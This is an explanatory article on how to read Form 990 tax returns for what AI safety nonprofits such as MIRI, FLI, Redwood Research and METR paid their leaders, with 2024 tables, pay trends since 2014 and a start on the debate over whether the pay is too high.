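# What AI safety nonprofits pay their leaders: the Form 990 record

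## How to find and read the pay figures in a Form 990

AI safety nonprofits study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm and try to prevent it through research, testing of AI models, training and advocacy. The best-known ones in the United States include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants and campaigns on AI policy; the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which combines research with public advocacy; Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may not be trustworthy; METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own; and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. All six are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so they pay no income tax on what they raise and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, federal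 law requires them to file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year and show it to anyone who asks. The form includes a table of the people in charge and what they earned.

### Finding the right return

The easiest place to start is Nonprofit Explorer, a free database where the news organization ProPublica publishes Form 990 filings. Searching by employer identification number is safer than searching by name because FLI, for example, has sister groups with similar names, such as the Future of Life Foundation. MIRI's number is 58-2565917 and FLI's is 47-1052538.

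Each organization has one entry, with the newest year at the top. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* goes back to 2001, and from 2014 onward each year's summary includes names and pay. ProPublica warns on the page that its figures may not reflect an amended return, and that a second download link for the same year may be an amendment. The summary's "Executive Compensation" line is easy to misread because it is the organization's total spending on officers, directors and key employees. At MIRI, that total more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, although no leader's pay did.

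The heading "Fiscal Year Ending Dec. 2024" identifies the tax year, the year the return covers. The IRS asks for pay by calendar year, so a return for a fiscal year ending in June 2024 lists pay for calendar 2023. MIRI and FLI both end their fiscal years in December, so their pay figures cover the same year as the rest of the return.

Returns come out late. An organization must file by the 15th day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, which is May 15 for a calendar-year filer, and can get an automatic six-month extension on request. MIRI's chief financial officer signed its 2024 return on November 7, 2025, so the public couldn't see what MIRI paid in January 2024 until almost two years later. Nonprofit Explorer's entries for MIRI and FLI end with 2024, and returns for 2025 could arrive as late as mid-November 2026.

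The full return is worth opening after the summary, which leaves out hours worked, the split between salary and bonus, and any explanation of how the board set pay. Many groups also post their returns themselves. For example, the Future of Life Institute links to its latest one on its *Finances* page.

### Part VII: who is in the table and what the columns count

The pay table is in Part VII, Section A. The IRS prints the rules for whom to list at the top, as in MIRI's *Form 990* for 2024. An organization must list every current officer, director and trustee, including the unpaid ones. It must also list its key employees and the five best-paid of its other employees who earned over $100,000. It lists former officers, key employees and top earners if they received more than $100,000, and former directors if they received more than $10,000 as former directors.

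The IRS instructions define a "key employee" as someone who earns more than $150,000, has real power over either the whole organization or at least a tenth of its activities or budget, and is among the 20 best-paid employees who meet those two tests. Under the same instructions, the top manager and the top finance person count as officers, whatever their titles.

The table is a partial list. MIRI reported that 15 people received more than $100,000 in 2024, but only 11 of them appear by name.

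Form 990 reports each person's pay in three columns. Column D is reportable compensation, the amount on the wage form (W-2) or contractor form (1099) that the filing organization issued, including bonuses and taxable perks. Column E is reportable compensation from related organizations. The IRS treats two organizations as related when one controls the other, the same people control both, or one exists to support the other. Column F is an estimate of other compensation, such as employer retirement contributions, health insurance and deferred pay. The sum of the three columns is the person's total reported pay. This total can be slightly lower than their actual pay because the IRS lets filers omit some items under $10,000, though not retirement contributions or health benefits.

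People often quote column D alone, which badly understates some people's pay. For 2024, one MIRI employee has $296,735 in column D and $222,834 in column F, so column D leaves out more than two-fifths of the total. MIRI's chief financial officer has $0 in column D and $117,221 in column F, probably because the officer is a contractor abroad, who would not normally get a US wage or contractor form. In Schedule F, which covers foreign activities, MIRI reported spending exactly $117,221 on one contractor in North America outside the United States, for bookkeeping, budgeting and other administration.

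### Two rows from FLI's 2024 return

The pay figures for FLI's two most senior people show why all three columns matter. They come from *Future Of Life Institute*, the group's entry in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer.

| Form 990 column | Heading in Nonprofit Explorer | Anthony Aguirre, executive director | Max Tegmark, president |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: reportable compensation from FLI | Compensation | $474,839 | $0 |
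| E: pay from related organizations | Related | $0 | $457,840 |
| F: other compensation | Other | $38,783 | $0 |
| Total reported pay | (reader must add) | $513,622 | $457,840 |

Aguirre's total equals FLI's executive compensation line for the year because he was the only officer or director whom FLI itself paid.

Tegmark received $457,840, about 11% less than Aguirre, from an organization related to FLI, so a reader who looks only at the first column would take him for a volunteer. Jaan Tallinn, an unpaid FLI director and past donor, has zeros in all three columns.

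Part VII has no space for the payer's name. Schedule R of FLI's full return lists its related organizations, and the payer's own 2024 return should show $457,840 in column D. The payer is probably not the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark is also president and treasurer. Civic Intelligence's *MAX TEGMARK*, an automated compilation of tax returns matched by name, lists him there with $0 in compensation and $457,840 in "benefits". The "benefits" heading seems to include related-organization pay, since the site also uses it for the $409,755 that ProPublica lists as Tegmark's related-organization pay at FLI in 2023. If so, the Beneficial AI Foundation, like FLI, was reporting a payment made by another organization.

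Future of Life Foundation is a more likely payer. The 2025 *Financial Statements* of Future of Life Institute (FLI) list a debt of $430,343 to the foundation for consulting fees it had paid on FLI's behalf. FLI's debts to related organizations grew by $143,605 that year, so it owed them about $287,000 at the end of 2024. But FLI did not name the consultant, and the arrangement in 2024 may have been different. The payer's identity is an inference until someone matches the figure to a return.

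In this example, the same $457,840 seems to appear in at least two returns besides the payer's own, so adding up a person's income across several nonprofits' returns could count it more than once.

### Schedule J: salary, bonus and benefits

Organizations fill in Schedule J for anyone in the Part VII table whose total reported pay exceeds $150,000, and for a few others, such as listed former staff. The schedule splits reportable compensation into base pay, bonus and incentive pay, and everything else, and lists retirement and deferred pay separately from untaxed benefits. When someone's pay looks unusually high in one year, readers can check here whether it includes a bonus or other pay, such as severance, on top of salary. The final column shows any part of the year's pay that the organization already reported as deferred in an earlier year, so that readers comparing years don't count the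 same money twice.

On the first page of the schedule, the filer checks boxes to show whether it provided benefits such as first-class travel or housing, whether anyone received severance, and whether anyone's pay depended on the organization's revenue or net earnings. The filer also marks how it set the chief executive's pay, using methods such as a compensation committee, an outside consultant, a salary survey, or other groups' Forms 990.

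The totals in Schedule J should agree with Part VII, but filers make mistakes. MIRI reported total compensation of $247,249 for its president, Nate Soares, in Part VII and $267,249 in Schedule J. The difference is in his benefits, listed as $10,635 in Part VII and $30,635 in Schedule J, and it looks like a typing error. His benefits in 2023 were $9,959, which suggests the lower figure is correct.

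### What the law requires of the pay itself

The tax code sets no maximum for a charity salary, but compensation must be reasonable. Treasury regulations define reasonable compensation as what similar enterprises would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Those enterprises can include for-profit companies, which matters a good deal for nonprofits that recruit from the same pool of candidates as AI companies.

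Section 4958 of the code sets the penalties for pay that fails the test. It applies to anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, including voting board members, chief executives, finance chiefs and their close relatives. If such a person receives more than their services are worth, the surplus is an "excess benefit". They must repay it with interest and owe a tax of 25% of the surplus, plus a further 200% if they fail to repay in time. Board members and managers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10%, up to $20,000 per transaction. The charity must disclose any such transaction in its Form 990.

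A board can protect itself in advance. The regulations presume that pay is reasonable if the board takes these steps:

- People with no conflict of interest approve the pay before the organization commits to it.
- They obtain and rely on data about what comparable organizations pay for comparable work. For a charity with annual gross receipts under $1 million, figures from three comparable organizations are enough.
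- They write down the decision and the reasons for it at the time, normally within 60 days or by the next meeting, whichever is later.

The IRS can still challenge the pay, but it must produce evidence strong enough to undermine the board's data. A board that skips these steps loses the presumption but has not broken the law.

Part VI of the form has a yes-or-no question about this process, and an organization that answers yes must describe the process in Schedule O, the section for free-text notes. In its 2024 return, MIRI wrote that its board received compensation reports with industry salary data, and discussed and voted on the pay of officers and directors. Members with a conflict declared it and stayed out of both the discussion and the vote. The recusals matter because the board's chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also MIRI's paid head researcher, and only three of the five voting members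 counted as independent.

That account fits the first two steps fairly well, but it omits which employers or jobs MIRI used for comparison and where in the range its own salaries fell. MIRI's description would fit a comparison with either university researchers or engineers at AI companies, and the two could justify very different salaries.

Under a separate rule, Section 4960, the charity itself owes a 21% tax on whatever it and its related organizations pay a covered employee above $1 million in a year, and on certain large severance payments. When the tax was created in 2017, it covered each organization's five highest-paid employees, and anyone who had once been in that group stayed covered. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 widened it to all employees, including former employees who worked there in a tax year beginning after 2016. The change applies to tax years beginning after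 2025, so it will first affect returns for 2026, due in 2027. Nobody in MIRI's or FLI's 2024 pay table came near $1 million.

### Whose pay never reaches the form

Some AI safety groups file no Form 990 of their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, so its leaders' pay can be looked up in the university's public salary data. Other groups operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and employs staff on behalf of a project. The sponsor files one return for all its projects, and a project's leader appears in it only if they are one of the sponsor's officers, key employees or five best-paid other staff. Companies such as Anthropic do not file the form, even if they have a stated public-benefit purpose. Foreign charities report to their own regulators, and British ones usually publish the number of staff in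 each pay band without naming them.

Which form an organization files also depends on its size. An organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets files the shorter Form 990-EZ, according to ProPublica. That form has a pay table but no column for pay from related organizations, so a row like Tegmark's would be all zeros. An organization with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard, which contains no pay figures. Nonprofit Explorer leaves these groups out.

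Even a complete Part VII covers only what a person earned from the filing organization and related organizations. The one exception is that the filer must disclose when an unrelated organization pays someone for work done for the filer. The table leaves out speaking fees, investment income and personal gifts. It also leaves out any salary that Tegmark draws as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or Aguirre at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and anything the publisher pays them personally will not appear as pay in MIRI's return for that year.

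## What the leaders of each organization were paid in 2024

The table below compares pay in tax year 2024 because that is the newest year on Nonprofit Explorer for MIRI, FLI, Redwood Research and METR. Eight of the eleven leaders were paid between $247,000 and $323,000. The exceptions were Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who received about twice that, and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of FLI.

| Organization | Leader | Role | Reportable (D) | Related (E) | Other (F) | Total reported pay | Organization's spending |
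|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | board chair, head researcher | $599,970 | $0 | $12,018 | $611,988 | $6,508,701 |
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon | chief executive | $241,531 | $0 | $19,004 | $260,535 | $6,508,701 |
| MIRI | Nate Soares | president | $236,614 | $0 | $10,635 | $247,249 | $6,508,701 |
| FLI | Anthony Aguirre | executive director | $474,839 | $0 | $38,783 | $513,622 | $17,399,051 |
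| FLI | Max Tegmark | president | $0 | $457,840 | $0 | $457,840 | $17,399,051 |
| Redwood Research | Ryan Greenblatt | chief scientist | $314,922 | $0 | $7,688 | $322,610 | $2,922,498 |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris | chief executive | $272,164 | $0 | $11,301 | $283,465 | $2,922,498 |
| CAIS | Dan Hendrycks | executive director | – | – | – | about $321,000 | – |
| CAIS Action Fund | Varun Krovi | executive director | $274,168 | $0 | $19,807 | $293,975 | $2,394,762 |
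| METR | Beth Barnes | "CTO/CEO" | $172,737 | $75,637 | $6,416 | $254,790 | $8,234,524 |
| METR | Emma Abele | "CEO/COO" | $190,395 | $52,375 | $6,849 | $249,619 | $8,234,524 |

The MIRI and FLI rows come from the ProPublica entries used in the previous section. The Redwood data come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which lists Shlegeris under his first name, Michael, and the METR data come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR's full name. The rows for CAIS and its Action Fund come from two less direct sources. The table leaves out ARC, Palisade Research, Lightcone Infrastructure, the Center for Applied Rationality and Transluce, but their absence isn't evidence about what they pay.

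MIRI, FLI, Redwood and METR paid nothing to directors who had no staff job. The unpaid directors included Redwood's board chair and, at METR, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit.

### CAIS, its Action Fund and the $1 salary

The CAIS figure is the least certain in the table. It comes from *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page on Lucido, a website that compiles nonprofit pay data. The page lists an unnamed "Executive Dir.", the job Hendrycks holds, at $321k for 2024. Lucido rounds to the nearest thousand, and its figure probably includes benefits, because its totals for FAR.AI's leaders are about 4% above their base pay. The table omits CAIS's spending because the same page shows total expenses of $0, which can't be right for a group with $10.2 million in revenue and a paid staff. The return filed under CAIS's employer identification number, 88-1751310, would settle both amounts.

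The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Siviq, the Civic Intelligence site, reproduces the data from the fund's filing. Krovi worked full time as executive director and was paid $293,975. Hendrycks worked five hours a week as president, and the filing lists zero for him in all three pay columns. The two organizations had different executive directors, so Krovi's pay could easily be mistaken for Hendrycks's.

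The Action Fund's return can't be used to check what CAIS paid Hendrycks. It lists zero for his pay from related organizations, but the fund reported that it had no related organizations, so it had nothing to enter in that column. This is a little surprising, because the fund also reported that its accounts were part of a consolidated audit, which usually means that one organization controls another.

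Hendrycks's $1 salary comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People sometimes repeat it as his CAIS salary, but CAIS paid him about $321,000. *Dan Hendrycks* (SCAI, 2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government website, describes him as executive director of CAIS and, separately, as an adviser to xAI since 2023 with a "symbolic $1 salary and no equity". He later took on a similar role at Scale AI, a company that labels training data, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

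### METR's split year

METR began as the model-testing team at ARC, and 2024 was the first year it had its own finances. It ended the year with $5,404,631 in net assets, which exactly equals its revenue minus its spending, so it started the year with no net assets.

Six people in METR's pay table, including Barnes and Abele, also received pay from a related organization, most likely ARC. For Barnes and three other staff members, that pay made up 30% to 33% of their reportable pay, which is consistent with another employer running the payroll for roughly the first four months of the year. The share was 22% for Abele and 40% for METR's secretary, so people may have moved to METR's payroll at different times. The other five paid people in the table had no related-organization pay, perhaps because they joined after the move.

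All of this is consistent with ARC being the payer but, as with Tegmark's pay, that is an inference until someone checks METR's Schedule R or the payer's own return. ARC's return might not list Barnes, because $75,637 is below the $100,000 reporting threshold for former staff.

Barnes was the third-best-paid person at METR by the total of all three columns, but the split puts her seventh by column D alone. It will also distort comparisons with the next return. If METR paid her at the same rate for the whole of 2025, her column D figure would rise by about 44% without any raise.

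The table uses METR's own titles. Barnes is listed as "CTO/CEO" and Abele as "CEO/COO", probably because Barnes took over from Abele as chief executive during the year. If so, neither row shows a full year's pay for running METR.

### Groups that are harder to place

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, filed a return for 2024, but it has no usable pay figure. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces a Form 990-EZ, the shorter return, for the first year of a new corporation. The corporation spent $84,231, more than half of it on contractors and professional fees. Its four officers, including the president, Tamay Besiroglu, and the treasurer, Jaime Sevilla, each worked between one and four hours a week and received $0. Epoch was publishing research faster than this budget could have supported, so another organization was almost certainly paying its staff, and the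 $0 figures don't show that its leaders worked for free.

Siviq also ranks that $0 above the top officer pay at 84% of similar nonprofits, presumably because of how it handles ties. Aggregators are useful for finding a return, but their scores and totals need checking against the return itself.

FAR.AI links to its Form 990 for 2024 on its web page *We are committed to transparency*. Impala's *FAR AI INC*, another aggregator page, puts FAR.AI's 2024 budget at around $7.1 million, between MIRI's and METR's. Lucido's *FAR AI INC* lists pay for 2023, when Gleave received $150,056 and his co-founder Karl Berzins received $167,857. Both amounts are well below every total in the table, though they are a year older.

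According to Lucido, the 2023 return of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative lists two co-directors of MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, and one was paid about $155,000. Someone who searched only for a return in MATS's name would have missed them because they appear in a different charity's return, so it can help to search by job title as well.

### Chief executives who earn less than their researchers

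Bourgon runs MIRI but was its fourth-highest-paid person in 2024. Yudkowsky received more than twice as much, and two researchers received $519,569 and $302,026. More than 40% of each researcher's total was other compensation. If that includes deferred pay that built up over several years, their ordinary annual pay could be closer to Bourgon's or below it.

At Redwood, Greenblatt received 14% more than Shlegeris. Pay varied least at METR, where ten of the eleven paid people in its table received between $220,000 and $275,000. One member of its technical staff ($274,455) and one member of its policy staff ($259,037) earned slightly more than Barnes.

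At FLI, Aguirre was paid 89% more than the next-highest-paid person on its own payroll, the director of its futures program. CAIS paid its executive director about $321,000 and its next-highest-paid employee, a policy lead, about $213,000. At the Action Fund, Krovi received more than twice as much as the senior policy counsel.

One explanation is that Redwood, METR and MIRI employ researchers whom AI companies would also like to hire, while FLI mostly makes grants and runs campaigns. I expect competition for researchers to raise their pay relative to managers' pay.

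This explanation does not fit CAIS well, because CAIS also does technical research, and the three research engineers in its table received between $144,000 and $192,000.

The contrast between managers and researchers is also less sharp than their titles suggest. Shlegeris and Barnes both do research as well as manage. Yudkowsky earns more than Bourgon but is not simply his subordinate, because he chairs the board that oversees Bourgon.

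### Pay as a share of spending

Donors often divide a leader's pay by the organization's total spending. The next table does this, counting only columns D and F to exclude pay from related organizations. The last column divides the same pay by the organization's wages, which are the sum of its lines for executive compensation and for other salaries and wages.

| Leader | Pay (D + F) | Share of spending | Share of wages |
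|---|---|---|---|
| Krovi, CAIS Action Fund | $293,975 | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Greenblatt, Redwood | $322,610 | 11.0% | 43.5% |
| Shlegeris, Redwood | $283,465 | 9.7% | 38.2% |
| Yudkowsky, MIRI | $611,988 | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Bourgon, MIRI | $260,535 | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Soares, MIRI | $247,249 | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Aguirre, FLI | $513,622 | 3.0% | 18.1% |
| Abele, METR | $197,244 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Barnes, METR | $179,153 | 2.2% | 4.4% |

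The share of spending that goes to a leader's pay depends heavily on the size of the budget. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris have almost the same share, although Yudkowsky received more than twice as much money. Aguirre's pay would be 17.6% of Redwood's budget, and Yudkowsky's would be 3.5% of FLI's. Shlegeris's share was about 2.2% in 2023, then jumped because Redwood's spending fell by more than three-quarters while his pay barely changed.

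A leader's share also depends on what the organization spends its money on. Wages made up about 16% of FLI's spending and 66% of MIRI's, so Aguirre's pay was a smaller share of FLI's budget than Yudkowsky's was of MIRI's, but a larger share of the wages. The Action Fund spent nearly three-quarters of its money on outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, so Krovi's salary made up much of its small payroll. Redwood paid almost all its wages to its two leaders and a researcher who left in July, and spent about $2.2 million on things other than wages.

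Tegmark is not in this table because another organization paid him. If FLI ultimately covered his pay, its two leaders' combined pay would be 5.6% of its spending.

Some sites divide pay by revenue instead of spending, which is worse because donations to these groups arrive unevenly. Siviq puts Krovi's pay at 8.2% of the Action Fund's revenue, compared with 12.3% of its spending. Shlegeris's pay was almost 13 times Redwood's revenue, because Redwood took in only $22,060 that year and drew on its reserves.

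The share of spending is mainly useful to donors as an upper limit on what a pay cut could free up for other work. Halving Yudkowsky's pay would have saved MIRI about $306,000, or 4.7% of its spending. Halving Aguirre's would have saved FLI about $257,000, or 1.5%. For donors who care about the total wage bill, MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists $4,895,175 for all salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, three-quarters of what MIRI spent.

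Another gift to MIRI in 2024 would, at first, have made its reserves last longer. MIRI received $595,907 in contributions that year, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky, and spent almost $5 million more than it took in. It ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets, enough for about 28 months at the same rate of spending. Yudkowsky's share of spending does not mean that $9,400 of a $100,000 gift would go to him, unless the board tied his pay to fundraising.

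## How the pay has changed over the years

Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay at MIRI tripled in 2023. FLI paid its officers nothing until 2021 and then paid two of them several hundred thousand dollars each. Buck Shlegeris has had no raise at Redwood since 2022.

The figures below are reportable compensation, which excludes benefits. They are easier to compare over time than total reported pay, because some groups have changed how they report benefits. FLI, for example, listed no benefits for Anthony Aguirre in 2022 and $26,903 in 2023.

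### MIRI since 2014

MIRI said Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year in early 2011. *SIAI Fundraising*, a 2011 review of the filings, put his raises at 20% in 2008 and 7.8% in 2009. ProPublica lists MIRI's pay by name from 2014 onward.

| Tax year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Bourgon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $103,120 | – | – |
| 2015 | $112,040 | $66,250 | – |
| 2016 | $122,490 | $70,000 | $76,394 |
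| 2017 | $125,000 | $70,000 | $79,411 |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $78,891 |
| 2019 | $147,697 | $128,290 | $98,138 |
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $99,896 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $108,186 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $146,510 |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $149,883 |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $241,531 |

Until 2022, Yudkowsky's pay rose fairly steadily and the other two were catching up with him. Nate Soares earned 57% as much as Yudkowsky in 2016 and 88% as much in 2022. In 2023 he earned only 36% as much, even though he had just had a 24% raise. Yudkowsky earned $2.4 million at MIRI over these eleven years, nearly half of it in the last two.

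Prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024, so part of the growth is inflation. The next table converts each leader's first figure to 2024 dollars using the US consumer price index.

| Leader | First year | Pay that year | In 2024 dollars | Pay in 2024 | Real increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2014 | $103,120 | about $137,000 | $599,970 | 4.4 times |
| Soares | 2015 | $66,250 | about $88,000 | $236,614 | 2.7 times |
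| Bourgon | 2016 | $76,394 | about $100,000 | $241,531 | 2.4 times |

Apart from the 2023 raise, Yudkowsky's pay history looks unremarkable. After inflation, his pay rose by about 48% in the eight years to 2022 and by less than 2% between 2023 and 2024.

MIRI paid a staff researcher $599,902 in 2021, $68 less than Yudkowsky earned in 2024 and 3.6 times what he earned in 2021. At least one employee earned more than Yudkowsky in every year from 2018 to 2022, and five did in 2020. But before 2023, MIRI had not paid any of its leaders close to $600,000.

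### What could explain the 2023 raise

MIRI does not seem to have explained the raise publicly. Its 2024 return describes how the board approves pay, but not why anyone's pay changed. The filings do help rule out some explanations.

Yudkowsky earned slightly more the next year, so the earlier amount did not come from a one-time bonus. Schedule J for 2024 also shows his reportable pay as a single amount, not as a salary plus a bonus.

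Longer hours don't explain the increase either. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which collects his entries from MIRI's returns, lists 60 hours a week for every year through 2022 and 40 hours from 2023. If those hours are accurate, his pay rose from about $60 an hour to about $276. But MIRI also reported 60 hours for Soares and Malo Bourgon in 2022 and 40 hours for both in 2024, so it probably changed how it reports hours.

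A new role is a better explanation for Yudkowsky's raise. His title in the returns changed in 2023 from director and secretary to board chair and head researcher. That same year, MIRI promoted Bourgon from chief operating officer to chief executive, first as a trial in February and then officially in June. But Bourgon's pay rose only 2% in 2023, and his 61% raise came a year later. If MIRI was paying for new responsibilities, it did so much sooner for Yudkowsky than for Bourgon.

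MIRI may also have changed which employers it compares itself with. In its 2022 return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, MIRI wrote that its board used pay data from similar organizations. By 2024, MIRI was describing "industry salary comparison data". If the board had started looking at AI companies instead of other nonprofits, it would have had a reason to raise a head researcher's salary. But the change in wording is weak evidence, because the 2022 wording closely follows the Treasury regulations and MIRI had changed tax preparers by 2024.

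MIRI's wages per employee, excluding Yudkowsky's, grew by roughly 27% between 2022 and 2024. His pay grew by 219% over the same period, so a general raise accounts for only a small part of his increase.

MIRI could afford the raise because it took in $25.6 million in 2021, more than three times as much as in any earlier year on Nonprofit Explorer. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor among that year's major donors. By 2023 contributions had fallen to $1.2 million, and MIRI spent $5 million more than it took in that year, so it was paying the higher salary partly out of reserves.

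### FLI, Redwood, CAIS and ARC

The next table adds pay from related organizations to reportable compensation, because two of these leaders moved to another organization's payroll in 2023.

| Leader | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre, FLI | $62,118 | $391,144 | $466,686 | $474,839 |
| Max Tegmark, FLI | $0 | $466,421 | $409,755 | $457,840 |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood | $56,250 | $273,567 | $272,175 | $272,164 |
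| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood | – | $292,284 | $314,931 | $314,922 |
| Nathaniel Thomas, Redwood | $56,250 | $274,361 | $274,424 | $0 |

FLI reported no officer pay and no other wages from 2014 to 2020, according to ProPublica, so anyone who worked for it in those years was a volunteer, a contractor or on another organization's payroll. Contributions rose from about $482,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, mostly because of one cryptocurrency gift. FLI paid Aguirre $62,118 in 2021 and began paying both him and Tegmark six-figure salaries in 2022.

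The gift probably explains why FLI started paying its officers when it did, but FLI did not keep the money for long. It spent $379 million in 2022, and its net assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to $1.2 million at the end of 2023. The salaries continued, and have since depended on new donations or, in Tegmark's case, on the funding of the related organization that pays him.

Redwood shows almost the opposite pattern. ProPublica lists Shlegeris as chief technology officer in 2022 and chief executive from 2023, but his pay fell by about $1,400. After inflation, he earned about 7% less in 2024 than in 2022. Greenblatt went from member of technical staff to chief scientist between 2023 and 2024, and his pay changed by $9. Redwood seems to set salaries without much regard to titles, at least for these two.

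The highest reported pay at CAIS rose 45%, from about $221,000 in 2023 to about $321,000 in 2024. If the 2024 figure includes benefits and the 2023 figure does not, pay rose somewhat less than that, but benefits are unlikely to account for most of the $100,000 difference.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, took no pay from it in 2023. Civic Intelligence reproduces that year's return, which lists him as board chair, working 40 hours a week for $0. ARC paid its best-paid researcher $298,652 and its treasurer $151,507. ARC took in $10 million that year and ended it with $7.1 million in net assets, so a lack of money does not explain his $0. His $0 is a poor guide to the going rate for running a group like ARC, because most people could not afford to work full time for nothing.

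### How false trends arise

The executive compensation line is badly misleading about pay at MIRI. It grew almost sixfold between 2022 and 2024, while MIRI's total wages grew by about 22%.

| Tax year | Executive compensation line | Other salaries and wages | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $536,744 | $3,003,402 | $3,540,146 |
| 2023 | $1,312,328 | $2,810,326 | $4,122,654 |
| 2024 | $3,132,826 | $1,173,478 | $4,306,304 |

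MIRI changed how it calculated the line in 2023. From 2016 to 2022, the line matched the total reported pay of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon, including benefits, to within a dollar. In 2023 it matched the reportable compensation, without benefits, of those three, the deputy chief executive and a research fellow whom Lucido labels a key employee. The line rose by $775,584 that year, but the three leaders' reportable compensation rose by $428,657, mostly because of Yudkowsky's raise.

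In 2024 the same five people earned $1,513,779, about $201,000 more than the year before. Adding all their benefits and the chief financial officer's pay brings the total to $1,701,175, so at least $1.4 million of the $3.1 million must be pay for other staff.

In 2024, the executive line exceeded the five people's pay by $1,619,047, and the other wage line fell by almost the same amount, $1,636,848. So MIRI did reclassify staff, at least in the sense that it moved their pay from one line to the other.

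The pay tables support the same conclusion. Lucido's page on the 2023 return labels five of MIRI's researchers and communications staff as "highest compensated" employees, and pay for that group belongs in the other wage line. MIRI's 2024 table has six people with the title "Employee", two of whom were among the five in 2023. The form has room for only five "highest compensated" employees, so MIRI either put at least one of the six in another category or listed one too many. The return doesn't include a reason, but MIRI may have decided that some of them had become key employees, or it may have added up pay for the wrong group.

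Adding the two lines together avoids the problem. Measured this way, MIRI's wages rose by 4.5% between 2023 and 2024, while the executive line alone rose by 139%. The 2024 sum in the table is one dollar more than the $4,306,303 in employee salaries reported in MIRI's audited accounts.

A move to a related organization's payroll can also create a false trend. Tegmark's pay in column D dropped from $466,421 in 2022 to $0 in 2023, but his pay including the related-organization column fell by 12%. FLI's executive compensation line fell by almost half that year, largely because it didn't include him.

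Thomas, who was Redwood's first chief executive and later chaired its board, is an even clearer case. His column D pay fell by a third in 2023, from $274,361 to $183,333, but he also received $91,091 from a related organization, so his combined pay rose by $63. The fall to $0 in 2024 was a real drop, because by then he was an unpaid board chair.

Beth Barnes earned $224,576 at ARC in 2023. After her move to METR, she received $248,374 in 2024, about 11% more. METR itself paid $172,737 of that, which is 23% less than her ARC pay, and a related organization paid the other $75,637.

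First-year figures can be misleading too. Redwood's first return, for 2021, lists $56,250 each for Shlegeris, Thomas and the chief operating officer. That is a quarter of $225,000, so Redwood probably paid them for only about three months. If so, Shlegeris's annual rate of pay rose by about 22% in 2022, although the reported figure nearly quintupled. The first figures for CAIS, from 2022, also cover only part of a year, so they are a poor starting point for a trend.

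### Tax year 2025

MIRI's return for 2025 does not seem to be public yet, although extended returns were due in mid-November 2026. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the auditors signed in July 2026, give totals but do not list individuals' pay.

MIRI's spending on salaries fell by 10% in 2025, to $3,864,457, while its total spending rose by 18%. Spending on contract services almost doubled, to $1.46 million, so some of the work may have moved from employees to contractors. These totals don't show whether the leaders' pay fell. If Yudkowsky's pay stayed at its 2024 level, it would be 15.5% of the salary total, up from 13.9%.

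The accounts also list $377,593 in book sales and royalties, up from $6,272 in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, so MIRI itself probably received at least part of the book's income.

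## Whether the pay is too high: the arguments and how to test them

People were arguing about Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary when it was still under $100,000. A prospective donor to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reviewed its tax returns and posted *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) on LessWrong, a discussion site the institute had founded. The donor had guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, a programmer's salary discounted for nonprofit work. Yudkowsky earned somewhat more, but the donor thought the amount was reasonable because he could have made more as a software developer. Total pay for officers had jumped in 2006 and then fallen steadily while donations grew. The donor decided to give more than planned.

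An earlier draft of the review mistakenly treated $83,934 as a bonus. It also reported a 7.8% raise for Yudkowsky in 2009, when the returns showed him receiving about $95,000. He explained that the payroll company had paid him for the first month of 2010 in the 2009 tax year, and that his salary had stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. An extra month adds 8.3% to a year's pay, enough to account for the whole raise.

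Yudkowsky defended the salary in the comments, writing that he was on the "critical path" of the organization's mission and that if it paid him less, he would have to spend time and energy getting by on a smaller income. This is a good argument for a comfortable salary but a much weaker one for the 2023 raise, because another $385,000 a year seems unlikely to free up much more of his time. People who defend his current pay mostly point to what he could earn elsewhere.

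### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

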